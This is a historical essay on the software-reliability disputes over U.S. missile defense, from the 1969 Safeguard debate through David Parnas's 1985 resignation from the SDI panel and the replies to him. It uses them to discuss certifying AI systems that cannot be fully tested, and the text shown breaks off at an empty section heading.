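# What the missile defense software controversy teaches about certifying AI systems that cannot be fully tested

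## Missile defense and its software before 1985

A ballistic missile defense is a system of sensors, interceptor weapons and computers meant to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The United States has been developing such systems since the 1950s, and American scientists have argued for most of that time about whether they could work. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defense program. He argued that nobody could ever trust the program's software, because nobody could test it realistically before the war it was meant for. Engineers and officials disputed this for years. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers and governments have to decide whether to release AI systems when they cannot reproduce some possible failures in tests.

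In 1969, before Parnas, a few computer specialists made much the same complaint about an earlier missile defense system, which the United States went on to build.

### The half hour of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about thirty minutes to reach its target, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. Engineers divide the flight into phases, and the defending software must solve a different problem in each.

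A missile's rocket engines burn for roughly the first three to five minutes of flight, called the boost phase. The exhaust is bright enough for satellites to detect, and the missile still carries all its warheads together, so a single hit destroys them all. The software has to recognize the launches, work out where each booster is going and assign a weapon to it before the engines stop. A small final stage then releases the warheads and any decoys over several more minutes.

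The midcourse phase takes up most of the rest of the flight, about twenty minutes. Everything coasts through space, where a light balloon keeps pace with a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. The software must follow all the objects, judge which are warheads, and hand each track from one sensor to the next. A full Soviet attack in the 1980s might have included hundreds of thousands of objects.

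The terminal phase is the last minute or so, when the warheads fall back into the atmosphere. Drag strips away the lighter decoys, so it is far easier to tell the warheads from the decoys, but there is very little time left to act. According to *Fast Track For C3I* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Pentagon planners wanted a battle manager for this phase that would assess the attack, receive the authority to fire, conduct the fight against the falling warheads and report to a manager for the whole system.

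Battle-management software combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons across the entire defense. The argument came to center on this software because, as *SDI* (1988) from the congressional Office of Technology Assessment explains, nothing could make up for its loss. By contrast, if the software in one kind of sensor or weapon broke down, other kinds might make up for it.

### Errors, failures and tests

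An error is a fault in a program's instructions, and a failure is the wrong behavior that results when a particular input reaches that fault as the program runs. An error can therefore remain in a program for years without doing harm. Unlike hardware, software does not wear out, and replacing a program with a fresh copy does not help because the copy will fail on the same input. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. A program can meet its specification in full and still fail in use because the people who wrote the specification misjudged the situation.

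Testers run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, but they cannot try every input. The Office of Technology Assessment borrowed the computer scientist John Shore's example of a pocket calculator program that adds two eight-digit numbers. Counting negative numbers, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs, and testing them at one pair per second would take about 1.3 billion years. So testers pick scenarios that they think resemble real use. The most convincing kind of testing is realistic testing, which runs the complete system under the conditions it will meet in actual use.

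In certification, a responsible body decides, on stated evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Tests supply part of that evidence, but the certifier still has to judge how far the results apply to untested cases. Since every large program contains errors, the certifier looks for trustworthiness, meaning justified confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low.

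### The antiballistic missile debate of 1969

The Army had wanted an antiballistic missile (ABM) system since the late 1950s, and its first design, Nike-Zeus, intercepted an ICBM over the Pacific in 1962. But Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, repeatedly refused to deploy Nike-Zeus or its successor (Spinardi, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, 2010). He thought that the technology was premature, that the money would be better spent elsewhere, and that an arms race was likely. President Johnson overruled him, fearing that Republicans would accuse him of an "ABM gap" in the 1968 campaign. The resulting system, Sentinel, was meant mainly to protect American cities against the missiles that China might have in the 1970s, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *SENTINEL-SAFEGUARD* (1973).

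Many people in those cities did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In March 1969 President Nixon moved most of the planned sites away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard, and made protecting Minuteman missile silos against a Soviet attack its first priority. The equipment stayed the same, although it was now meant for a different purpose and a different enemy.

That same month outside scientists began to testify before Congress, which until then had relied on the Pentagon's experts for advice on weapons. All the former presidential science advisers opposed the system. Much of the critics' case was physics that an attentive senator could follow. They argued that decoys would confuse interceptors above the atmosphere and that enough Soviet warheads would overwhelm the defense. They also warned that each site depended on one large radar for guidance, so the site could not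 function without it, and that a single nuclear explosion at high altitude could block the radar's view of a region of the sky. On August 6 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a key vote, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor.

The best-known objection from computing came from J.C.R. Licklider, who had run the Pentagon's computing research office earlier in the 1960s. His essay "Underestimates and Overexpectations" appeared in a 1969 book on the ABM decision edited by the lawyer Abram Chayes and Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy. Licklider argued that planners had repeatedly underestimated the time and cost of software on large projects, and that expectations of how well the finished programs would work were too high. He thought people master a complex program by building it in stages, testing it heavily, and then operating it for a long time in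 conditions where mistakes do little harm. Missile defense software could at best be built in stages and tested heavily, without that long period of operation.

Daniel McCracken, who wrote widely used programming textbooks, led Computer Professionals Against the ABM, which told the public that the system's computers could not be relied on. Computer People for Peace was a separate group active in the same years. Greenbaum, one of its founders, recalls that it began by opposing military work as such, and its case did not depend on whether any particular program would run.

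Supporters of the system mostly answered the general charge that it would not work, and did not always answer it well. When the former astronaut John Glenn called the ABM a "false hope" because no one knew whether it worked, Nixon asked whether Glenn had known that the first space shot would work. Unlike a missile defense, however, the space program could try again after a failed launch. The Pentagon also appealed to expert opinion. John Foster, its director of research and engineering, cited an advisory committee's report in support of Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, replied that Foster's remarks implied recommendations the committee had never made. In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), Primack and von Hippel treat the episode as an example of officials misrepresenting confidential advice. If so, it was a poor start for certification, which depends on officials describing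 the evidence accurately.

The engineers who built Safeguard gave their own answer later, when they had a working system to point to.

### Safeguard

Safeguard as built had one long-range radar in North Dakota to detect incoming missiles and a second radar, the Missile Site Radar, to track them and guide the interceptors. Its two kinds of interceptor both carried nuclear warheads. Spartan intercepted missiles above the atmosphere, and Sprint, a very fast short-range missile, intercepted those that had entered it. Computers sent the radars new commands every few milliseconds, classified the targets, planned the battle and steered the interceptors. Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg (1975), in *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, counted 735,000 instructions in the real-time programs and about 1.4 million more instructions and statements in the support, installation and maintenance software. The work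 took 90 months.

One of the two main ways the builders tested these programs was a simulated battle. Engineers divided a site's computer into two partitions and ran the real battle software on the larger one. The smaller partition produced the radar echoes of an imaginary attack that programmers had scripted and stored on tape, and special hardware fed those echoes into the radar's receiver. This let the engineers load the software up to its "design traffic level", the heaviest load in the requirements. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test every form an attack might take, and they chose a demanding test case for each of the system's operating modes.

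Crews also tested the system with real missiles. Between 1969 and 1974, at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, they ran a prototype of the Missile Site Radar with live Sprints and Spartans. According to Bell Laboratories' project history, *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, they first tested the radar and missile hardware, then intercepts against a light threat, and then the guidance and tracking methods that Safeguard itself would use. For these tests the range fired one or two missiles at a time at the system. Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach* prefers to call the tests field experiments and defends their small scale. It says that under controlled conditions the testers could understand every anomaly, and that they learned things that mattered to the design, such as how a missile's tank breaks up in flight. It doubts that trials against the full design threat alone would have produced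 that data.

This is a good argument for using the experiments to design a system, but they left a large gap in the evidence for certifying one. The simulator could generate heavy traffic, but only the traffic its programmers had imagined. Tests at Kwajalein used real objects, but only a couple at a time. Nobody could combine the two kinds of test. Nor could anyone include the many nuclear explosions that would have occurred in a real engagement, because a 1963 treaty banned such explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

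The tests revealed mistakes of the kind that worried the critics. Victor Vyssotsky, who was responsible for developing the software, told the Office of Technology Assessment that trials of the prototype showed the programmers had prepared the system to survive the wrong set of faults. Because they had built a general mechanism for handling faults, they corrected this in a few weeks by changing perhaps a tenth of the operational code. The long-range radar had no prototype. Bell Laboratories' managers blamed this for major problems with the radar's software, because flaws in its requirements became clear only in the last stage of development. They advised that no large project should go ahead without a complete prototype and the time to test it extensively.

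Safeguard's first installed site was ready on schedule and met its performance specifications. Bell Laboratories' managers emphasized this because, they wrote, one of the main arguments against the system had been that it could not be built.

But in April 1970 the company had told the administration that it believed Safeguard would meet its technical specifications and that "its contribution to military missions will be very slight", as Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, reported to Nixon. Safeguard took its Missile Site Radar from Sentinel, which was meant to counter a light Chinese attack. One radar per site was a reasonable choice for that purpose, but it was a weak point against the Soviet Union. According to Spinardi, one Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack on the silos. The builders were right that they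 could meet the specification, but they doubted that meeting it was worth much. Anyone certifying Safeguard would have had to ask both whether it met the specification and how much that would contribute to defense.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one. The system's North Dakota site became fully operational on September 28, 1975. Within days the House of Representatives voted to deactivate it, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976, after more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars had been spent. It never fired at an enemy missile, so no one knows whether its software would have worked in battle.

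### Why Washington listened to physicists

The doubts Spinardi found in Nixon's files concern radars, decoys and numbers of warheads. Software appears among the components that had apparently performed well in tests. This is odd for a system so dependent on its computers, and Rebecca Slayton offers an explanation in *Arguments that Count* (2013).

On this account, experts persuade by using a "disciplinary repertoire", a stock of codified knowledge and mathematical rules that lets them present part of a political question as a technical one. Physicists had such a repertoire in the 1950s and 1960s. They could calculate what a radar would detect or how a decoy would fall, and opponents had to answer the calculation. Computing had nothing comparable. Licklider could make the true and important point that big software projects had gone badly before, but he had no accepted theory to show that the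 next one would fail, so a planner could reply that it would have better managers.

The science advisers of the time, many of them physicists, therefore assessed what they knew how to assess. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Slayton's *Arguments That Count* gives the example of a presidential panel under Wiesner, which reported that Nike-Zeus seemed well designed "from a data processing point of view". By Slayton's account, computing was not mentioned again for more than a decade.

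By 1985 computing had become an established science with its own departments, journals and body of results. Since the mid-1970s Pentagon officials had increasingly recognized that software was delaying their weapons, and people in the field spoke of a "software crisis". Critics were also better organized. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility dates from 1981, and *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces its history. Herbert Lin at MIT wrote a full technical report, *Software for ballistic missile defense*, and a draft was circulating widely early in 1985. Physicists and computer experts still argued differently, however. Slayton observes in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that physicists analyzed idealized systems, while computer experts analyzed complex and faulty ones and relied on appeals to common sense.

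Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, a largely admiring review of Slayton's book, objects that it leaves out funding and lobbying. The objection is reasonable, since the book sets out to explain why some arguments succeed. But it has less force for Safeguard, where the commercial interest was weak. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, doubted the system's value and wanted no more ABM contracts.

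Part of the silence about software may also have a simpler explanation. The critics already had good physical objections and did not need another kind. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who opposed SDI, asked why he should waste time on software when the system would fail for physical reasons. Slayton's thesis also explains only who got a hearing, and the physicists who got one in 1969 still lost the vote.

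### Reagan's speech and the Fletcher study

On March 23, 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This goal was far more ambitious than Safeguard's. A defense of the whole population would have to attack missiles from launch onward, partly with weapons in space, because waiting for the terminal phase would let a few warheads through to destroy cities. Safeguard had given engineers some experience of the terminal phase and the end of midcourse, but nobody had experience of fighting in the boost phase.

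The Pentagon asked a team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, to study whether the technology was feasible. A panel under Brockway McMillan wrote the fifth volume of the team's report, dated October 1983, on battle management, communications and data processing. So this time software was considered from the start. Cimbala (2014), in a review of *Arguments that Count*, quotes Slayton's finding that software was "the dominant computing challenge" from the Defense Department's first studies.

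The Fletcher study is usually quoted as estimating that the new system would need six to ten million lines of code. Safeguard's real-time programs contained 735,000 instructions, so the new system's software would be about ten times as large, and probably more, since one line of a high-level language can turn into many machine instructions. The estimate was also uncertain, because early estimates of program size are often wrong by a factor of three.

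The panel's first conclusion was that specifying, writing, testing and maintaining the battle-management software would be a task that "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty" anything yet done in civil or military computing. It asked for better programming tools, more work on simulation, and research on algorithms for the critical battle-management functions. It also warned against designing the weapons and sensors first and adding the software last. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) took up this warning two years later.

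## 1985: Parnas's argument that the software could never be trusted

In May 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program, invited David Parnas to join the Eastport Study Group, a small panel on battle-management computing. The panel was to identify the computer science problems that the United States would have to solve before deploying an effective missile defense. Members earned $1,000 a day. Parnas recalled in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987) that officials told him SDI was a way out of the arms race.

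Parnas was an American who taught at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. Computer scientists knew him best for "information hiding", a way of dividing a program into parts so that people working on one part need not know the inner details of the others. He had advised the Navy on its computers since the early 1970s, and in 1978 he began rewriting the software that navigated the A-7 fighter-bomber and aimed its weapons. So he did not oppose military work in general. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with Peace Magazine, he said he had expected to lose his Navy contracts for speaking out about SDI and was surprised to keep them.

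Parnas went to the panel's first meeting and then spent two weeks writing papers on the problems it was supposed to solve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. By the end he thought nobody would solve them. On June 28 he sent his resignation to Commander James Offutt, an SDIO official, along with eight short essays explaining it. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that Offutt granted it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not give reliable software, but said SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to find better ones. So the two men mostly agreed about the software of 1985 but disagreed about how much research could improve it.

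### One argument from eight essays

Two scientific magazines published the essays that year, and Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, told readers that they could take them in any order. Seven of them fit together into a single argument:

1. Software has far too many states for anyone to test them all, and its behavior can change abruptly from one input to the next. Success on the tested inputs therefore does not guarantee success on the others.
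2. Programmers make large programs reliable by trial and error, which takes realistic testing and then repairs while the program is in use.
3. Battle-management software would get neither. Nobody could stage a realistic attack beforehand, and a real attack would end too soon for repairs.
4. Nobody could write a specification for it that they could trust, because the enemy would decide much of what the software had to deal with.
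5. Better engineering methods, artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof would not make up for what was missing.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

The eighth essay is about how the Pentagon funds research.

### Why programs need trial and error

Bridges, engines and amplifiers mostly behave like continuous functions, so a small change in input causes only a small change in output. If a beam holds ten tonnes and twelve, an engineer can be sure it will hold eleven. But a program may handle the inputs 10 and 12 correctly and get 11 wrong, because a programmer wrote "greater than 11" where the rule should have been "11 or greater". Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

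Parnas accepted that some digital devices could be reliable. Engineers could test early digital machines exhaustively because they had few possible states. A modern computer has a huge number of states, but its designers build it from many copies of a few small circuits, and they can test each small circuit completely. Software has no such repetition. A program with forty independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion combinations, and a large program has far more than forty conditions.

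Programmers could cope with this by dividing a program into small modules that one person could fully understand, and by reasoning about it with mathematical logic, which does not need continuity. Parnas favored both but thought neither went far enough. Surprises arose when well-understood modules interacted, and the logical description of a real program was often harder to follow than the program itself.

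Most programmers tried to "think like a computer", in the words of a teacher Parnas quoted. They worked out what the machine should do first, then what it should do next, and so on. This works for a short program, but once there are branches and loops, the programmer has to remember all the ways the machine could have reached a given point, and eventually forgets one. When several computers run at the same time, there is no single sequence to think through. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle flight that, despite extensive testing, failed to start because events in its computers happened in an unlucky order.

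Parnas argued that much software is still good enough to use because programming is "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program once their testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and users then find more. The military kept debugging in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

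Fixing one error can also introduce another. Analysts put the chance of this at between 5 and 50 percent, according to Adams's 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. At 50 percent, removing one error takes two repairs on average. A program therefore needs a long period of use, and a single round of corrections before a war would not be enough.

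Licklider had made nearly the same point about gradual mastery in 1969, but he argued from past projects. Parnas added an explanation of why those projects had gone as they did. His explanation described how people had worked so far, and it did not prove that they could never work differently.

### The six characteristics of battle-management software

All of this applies to any large program. To show that SDI was a special case, Parnas listed six characteristics of its battle-management software and drew a conclusion from each.

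| Characteristic | What he concluded |
|---|---|
| **Unknown targets.** Nobody would know for certain how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved until the battle. | Programmers have to build assumptions about targets into the software. If the enemy can change the targets on the day, the software will probably contain subtle but fatal errors. |
| **An unpredictable network.** The attacker would try to destroy or jam some of the computers, sensors and links, and nobody could say which. | Known techniques for carrying on after a partial breakdown would not work. |
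| **No realistic test.** Nobody could run the system under real conditions before using it. | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in it. |
| **No time for repair.** The battle would leave little chance for people to step in and none for debugging. | The software would never go through the field repairs that make other programs reliable. |
| **Hard deadlines with an unknown load.** The amount of computing would depend on the attack, and the computers available would depend on the damage. | Engineers could not work out a schedule for the worst case, so they could not be confident of meeting the deadlines. |
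| **Many parts that change separately.** Most of the sensors and weapons would have large programs of their own, and different teams would keep modifying them. | The software would be far larger than any before it, and each change would make the next one harder to get right. |

Engineers know how to build systems that survive breakdowns, but Parnas said he had seen this succeed only when the designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A missile defense network under attack would meet none of these conditions. In Senate testimony in December 1985, which Adams summarizes, he added that spare copies do not help against design mistakes. If one copy of a program has a flaw, so do all the others, and they fail together, which engineers now call a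 common-cause failure.

The point about deadlines seems weaker. Safeguard's engineers also did not know how many warheads would come, so they set a maximum load and tested up to it. SDI's engineers could have done the same and decided in advance what the system should ignore in a larger attack. They still would not have known whether their maximum was high enough, but that uncertainty is about the enemy and would remain even if the software met every deadline.

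There was already some evidence that connecting many systems causes trouble. In one exercise, the military's worldwide command network moved messages at a satisfactory rate in routine operation but slowed badly when operators connected more regional centers. But Parnas said in a 1985 debate at MIT that his argument would hold whatever the length of the program, according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide for teaching the controversy to computing students. Many newspaper accounts began with the ten million lines of code, so a reader could easily think that a shorter program would have met his objection.

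Bowyer reduces the argument to three premises (an unknown specification, no realistic test and no time for repair) and suggests that many people would find the first enough by itself. Nobody can tell whether they have written the right software without knowing what it has to do. That is certainly hard to specify. In Adams's example, a Soviet missile is heading for a target in East Germany, and it is unclear whether the defense should fire.

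However, the unknown specification does not by itself show that the software could never be trusted. The programmers of a fighter jet do not know what the enemy will do either, but air forces trust fighter jets because they fly many missions and programmers correct the software between them. An unknown enemy is a much worse problem when there is only one battle. Bowyer's comparison of six kinds of computer system, including chess programs, telephone switching and nuclear power plants, supports this reading. He checked them for six features that make design and testing difficult, such as an adversary who sets the starting conditions, and found that only SDI had all six.

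### Why Parnas expected no rescue from research

Offutt hoped that new techniques would remove the difficulty. Parnas considered the candidate techniques one at a time, starting with the one he had helped to invent.

Academics had been recommending better engineering methods for years, but few military programmers used them. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to show that the methods worked by writing a second version of an existing real-time program. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. His team had shown that programmers could write complete requirements for military software, divide the program into modules that hide their details, specify each one precisely and document it formally. The team had not yet shown that this produced reliable code that ran fast enough and fitted in memory. He reported that the methods reduced errors and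 the need for testing but eliminated neither.

The more damaging finding was that the team did well where someone had built something similar before, but struggled elsewhere. For example, the team found it unexpectedly hard to design the program's mathematical model of the earth's shape so that other parts could use it without depending on its details. If good methods depend on experience of similar systems, they are least useful for a system that is the first of its kind. Parnas wrote that he could not build the missile defense system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

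Parnas exaggerated a little when he said that engineers had no experience with SDI battle management, since they had gained some from Safeguard for the last part of a missile's flight.

The artificial intelligence that worried Parnas was rule-based programming. Programmers interviewed human experts, turned the experts' rules of thumb into instructions, and added another rule whenever they met a case that the old rules did not cover. Parnas trusted such programs even less than badly organized ordinary ones, because "one never knows when the program will fail." The usual success story was a program that configured VAX computers, and he had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. SDI also lacked experts to interview. He doubted that anybody alive could reliably pick out warheads among objects in ballistic flight.

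Some of these objections do not apply to today's AI models, which learn from data instead of following rules that programmers took from experts, but the complaint about unpredictable failure still does. Forty years later, the abstract of his conference keynote, *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software* (Parnas, 2025), said that AI software always has been, and "always will be, untrustworthy".

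Automatic programming was the idea that people would write only the specification and a computer would produce the program. Parnas said the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had. In the 1940s it meant a machine that punched the holes in the paper tape for you. Each such step had made programs somewhat more reliable by leaving fewer details to get wrong. But people also make mistakes in specifications, and for SDI they lacked the information to write a good one.

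The last candidate was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. The Fletcher study's upper estimate for the SDI software was 20,000 times that length. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he thought its assumptions extremely unrealistic. He also pointed out that mathematicians publish wrong proofs, and that a long proof gives little assurance if only its author has read it.

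Parnas's objections about the size of programs and the power of the tools described the state of the art in 1985, and both proof and automatic programming have since improved a great deal. But his objection about the specification does not depend on the tools. Even a perfect proof shows only that the program does what the specification requires, so if the specification is wrong about the enemy's decoys, the program will be too.

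### Who was to judge

In the essay on research funding, Parnas answered people who had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the money would pay for good research. He raised the moral question of whether this was honest but left it open. He objected instead that the Pentagon would spend the money badly, because most officials who chose military research projects were neither successful researchers nor experienced system builders. He also wrote that no one on his own panel had built actual battle-management software, and that all its members stood to profit if the program continued.

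Parnas was saying that SDIO had picked panel members without the right experience and given them a reason to say yes. This was probably unfair to some of them. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced "that it's either feasible or infeasible". Parnas's criticism also has no bearing on whether the software could work. But it matters for certification, because if the evidence about a system will always be incomplete, a great deal depends on the judgment of the people who weigh it.

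### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Parnas and the people who argued with him moved between three claims: that nobody could build the software, that nobody could make it free of errors, and that nobody could know it would work. Parnas made the first claim in the introduction to his essays, where he wrote that such systems "cannot be built". But he also told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it," which would be a strange worry if building it were impossible.

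His premises easily support the claim about errors, which nobody seriously disputed. It is the least useful of the three claims, because many errors never cause a serious failure. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories who served on another of the Pentagon's SDI panels, told a Senate subcommittee that a large system could compensate for its errors. If errors alone made software untrustworthy, nobody could trust the telephone network or the Navy's aircraft. Parnas did not claim that they did. According to Adams, he told the same subcommittee that people can build reliable software when they know all the requirements and can control and predict what the software does, and that the telephone system met those conditions.

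Parnas's premises give good reasons to expect that a first version of the software would fail in its first battle, but they do not rule out that a very good team, with some luck, could write a program that worked. Frederick Brooks, probably the best-known authority on managing large software projects, said he saw no reason why engineers could not build what SDI required with existing technology. Parnas relied on his own expert judgment and a generalization to argue otherwise. In a debate at Stanford in December 1985, he said that human beings cannot build software that is right before they test it, according to an account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic mailing list. This is a very good generalization, but it comes from experience and could have exceptions.

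The premises do support the claim that no one could know whether the software would work. Suppose two teams each write the software, and one program would stop an attack while the other would collapse a minute into it. Both pass every test possible in peacetime. The government cannot tell which is which, so it has no good reason to rely on either, even though one is excellent. This is true however talented the programmers are. In the MIT debate, Parnas made his claim about knowledge, saying it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed", as quoted by Bowyer in *Video Review*. Seitz, on the other side, described a way of organizing the software so that engineers could build it reliably. Bowyer sums up the exchange, admitting that he oversimplifies, as "We can't test it" met by "We can build it."

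Even so, "with any confidence" is too strong. Engineers would learn something from tests of the parts, simulated battles and trials against a few real missiles, and some bad programs would fail them. Parnas stated his standard better elsewhere. He wrote in the same essay that the President's goal required "extremely high confidence". When Brooks asked how good was good enough, Parnas replied in a letter to the magazine *Computer* that "we must know that the system will not fail catastrophically." His conclusion is defensible if it means that no evidence available before a war could justify as much confidence as the goal required.

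That version depends on the goal. If 10,000 warheads are launched, a defense that stops 99.9 percent of them still lets ten through. A defense meant to replace the threat of retaliation therefore has to be close to perfect, and its owners have to know that it is. A defense with a less ambitious goal could rely on weaker evidence. At MIT, Parnas offered a more everyday standard, the confidence you have that your car will start when you turn the key. That standard is more demanding than it sounds, because drivers get that confidence from having started the car hundreds of times.

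Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that does not trust its defense cannot give up nuclear deterrence, so Reagan's goal would be out of reach even if the software would have worked. At Stanford he added that the Soviet Union would have to plan as though the defense did work, and that the results would be bad for the United States. His point about deterrence follows closely from his argument about the software, but his prediction about Soviet behavior is a political judgment on which a computer scientist has no special authority.

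### Lin, Jacky, and Nelson and Redell

Parnas became the best-known critic of SDI's software, but others had begun criticizing it before him. Jonathan Jacky's article "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" appeared in the June 1985 issue of The Atlantic, the month Parnas resigned. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. The Atlantic article also covered the extravagant predictions people were then making about artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon was funding for use in weapons under a separate program. Greg Nelson and David Redell, computer scientists at the Digital Equipment Corporation, wrote another critique, "The Star Wars Computer System".

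Herbert Lin's work was the earliest and most cautious. The draft of his MIT report on ballistic missile defense (BMD) that circulated from February 1985 was titled "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?", but Lin dropped the question from the final title. By August a contributor to RISKS (1985), a new electronic digest about the dangers of computers, was complaining that people had already discussed "the Lin paper" at length elsewhere. In December Lin reached a much larger audience with *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* in Scientific American. According to its summary line, developing reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

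Lin's claim about what could be known was easier to defend than Parnas's. In a Technology Review article that Adams quotes, he wrote that nobody could know with certainty how the software would perform in a large attack. The record of other large software systems suggested to him that the public should have "very little" confidence in a system that no single person could understand and nobody could test in operation. This allows tests and simulations to justify some confidence, but it is still a damning verdict on a system meant to protect a whole country from nuclear weapons.

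Lin also responded to supporters of SDI who often listed achievements that experts had once called impossible. He answered that calling something impossible does not make it possible.

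## 1985 to 1986: replies from precedent, simulation and deterrence

John McCarthy of Stanford was probably the most eminent computer scientist to answer the critics. He had helped found the field of artificial intelligence and had developed some of the main methods for proving programs correct. His computer files contain unpublished drafts of a letter and several statements about SDI from July and August 1985. But in September he wrote in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985) that he had made the same point in letters to three congressmen. Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's main scientific defenders, had suggested the letters.

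### No law against large programs

McCarthy's *Statement on SDI*, a draft dated August 7, 1985, was partly a reply to the computer scientist Anthony Ralston. The magazine *Science* had quoted Ralston as seeing no prospect of anyone writing ten million correct lines of code. McCarthy's main point was that no principle of computer science stops people from writing ten million correct lines, or a hundred million.

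He was right about that. Theorists have proved that no single procedure can check every possible program, but the proof does not rule out checking a particular one.

However, Parnas had argued from how programmers work and how their programs turn out, not from a law. Such a pattern can be good evidence without being a law. For example, programmers expect the first draft of a long program to contain a mistake, even though no law requires it.

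McCarthy's reply also deals with whether people could build the software, but leaves open whether they could know that it worked. He came close to agreeing with Parnas on that second question. In the September statement, he said SDI might work very well without anyone being able "to be sure that it is that good". He meant this to be reassuring, because he thought doubts about a new weapon discourage the other side from attacking before the weapon is ready.

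His earliest notes were more cautious than the letter based on them. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file dated July 28, he wrote that nobody yet knew the computing requirements and that only a few programs of ten million instructions were in operation. He thought it "quite possible" that the SDI programs would be very demanding, in which case researchers could improve their methods of proof while others developed the hardware. The same file contains editing notes to delete that passage and add the telephone network as a precedent.

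### The telephone network

In his draft letter of July 31, 1985, McCarthy wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. The editing notes from three days earlier had described the program as about as long as the Fletcher estimate, or roughly ten million lines. Neither draft gives a source. More importantly, McCarthy claimed in the letter that the program "worked well from the moment it was put into operation" although nobody had tested it "in battle".

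That is a misleading picture of how AT&T introduced electronic switching. The company put its first large electronic switch into service in 1965 and replaced the older equipment exchange by exchange over the following decades, so new switches joined a network that already worked. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto, writing in the Arms-Discussion Digest, thought the telephone system might well be more complex than SDI battle management would ever be, but he pointed out that it had run for many years before software played any significant part in it. Even so, according to Adams, designers and maintainers at Bell Laboratories wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests.

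Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories made a better version of the argument to the Senate in December 1985. He said that the telephone network as a whole was more reliable than its individual components and kept working through small failures. Gordon reported Parnas's reply that people had used the telephone system extensively and that it had no enemy trying to make it fail. Adams reproduces a table in which the Office of Technology Assessment looked for seven characteristics of dependable systems, such as heavy use, a predictable environment and minor consequences of failure. The telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked five, and nobody could yet say whether it would have the other two, simple design and disciplined development.

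Kuhn later studied the network's reliability in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), using two years of outages that each affected more than 30,000 customers. The network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, and software errors caused only 2 percent of the downtime, weighted by the number of customers affected. These findings count against the view that large programs are bound to be unreliable.

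Kuhn credited the telephone network's reliability partly to good programming. About half the software in a switch existed to detect and correct errors. But the switches could also send calls around a failed part of the network, and operators watched them day and night. Engineers could repair a switch's software from thousands of miles away, and restarting it was often enough as a temporary fix. The average software outage lasted 119 minutes, about four times as long as an ICBM's flight. Overloads caused 44 percent of the downtime, far more than software did, because telephone companies had decided that enough capacity for every rare peak was not worth the money. A missile attack would create such a peak in the defense system's load, and the enemy would decide how large it was.

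The recovery software could itself cause trouble. Of the 44 software outages in Kuhn's data, 31 began while a system was recovering from something else. The worst example, on January 15, 1990, came before his study. A long-distance switch in New York took itself out of service and then returned. When neighboring switches tried to update their records of its condition, a fault in their software made them shut down and restart too. The switches all ran the same software, so the fault spread from one to the next, and AT&T needed about nine hours to restore normal service.

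The network recovered because engineers had those nine hours to work on it. The network is a fair precedent for software that people can use, watch and repair for years. Parnas had never denied that such software could become reliable.

### Missiles, ships and banks

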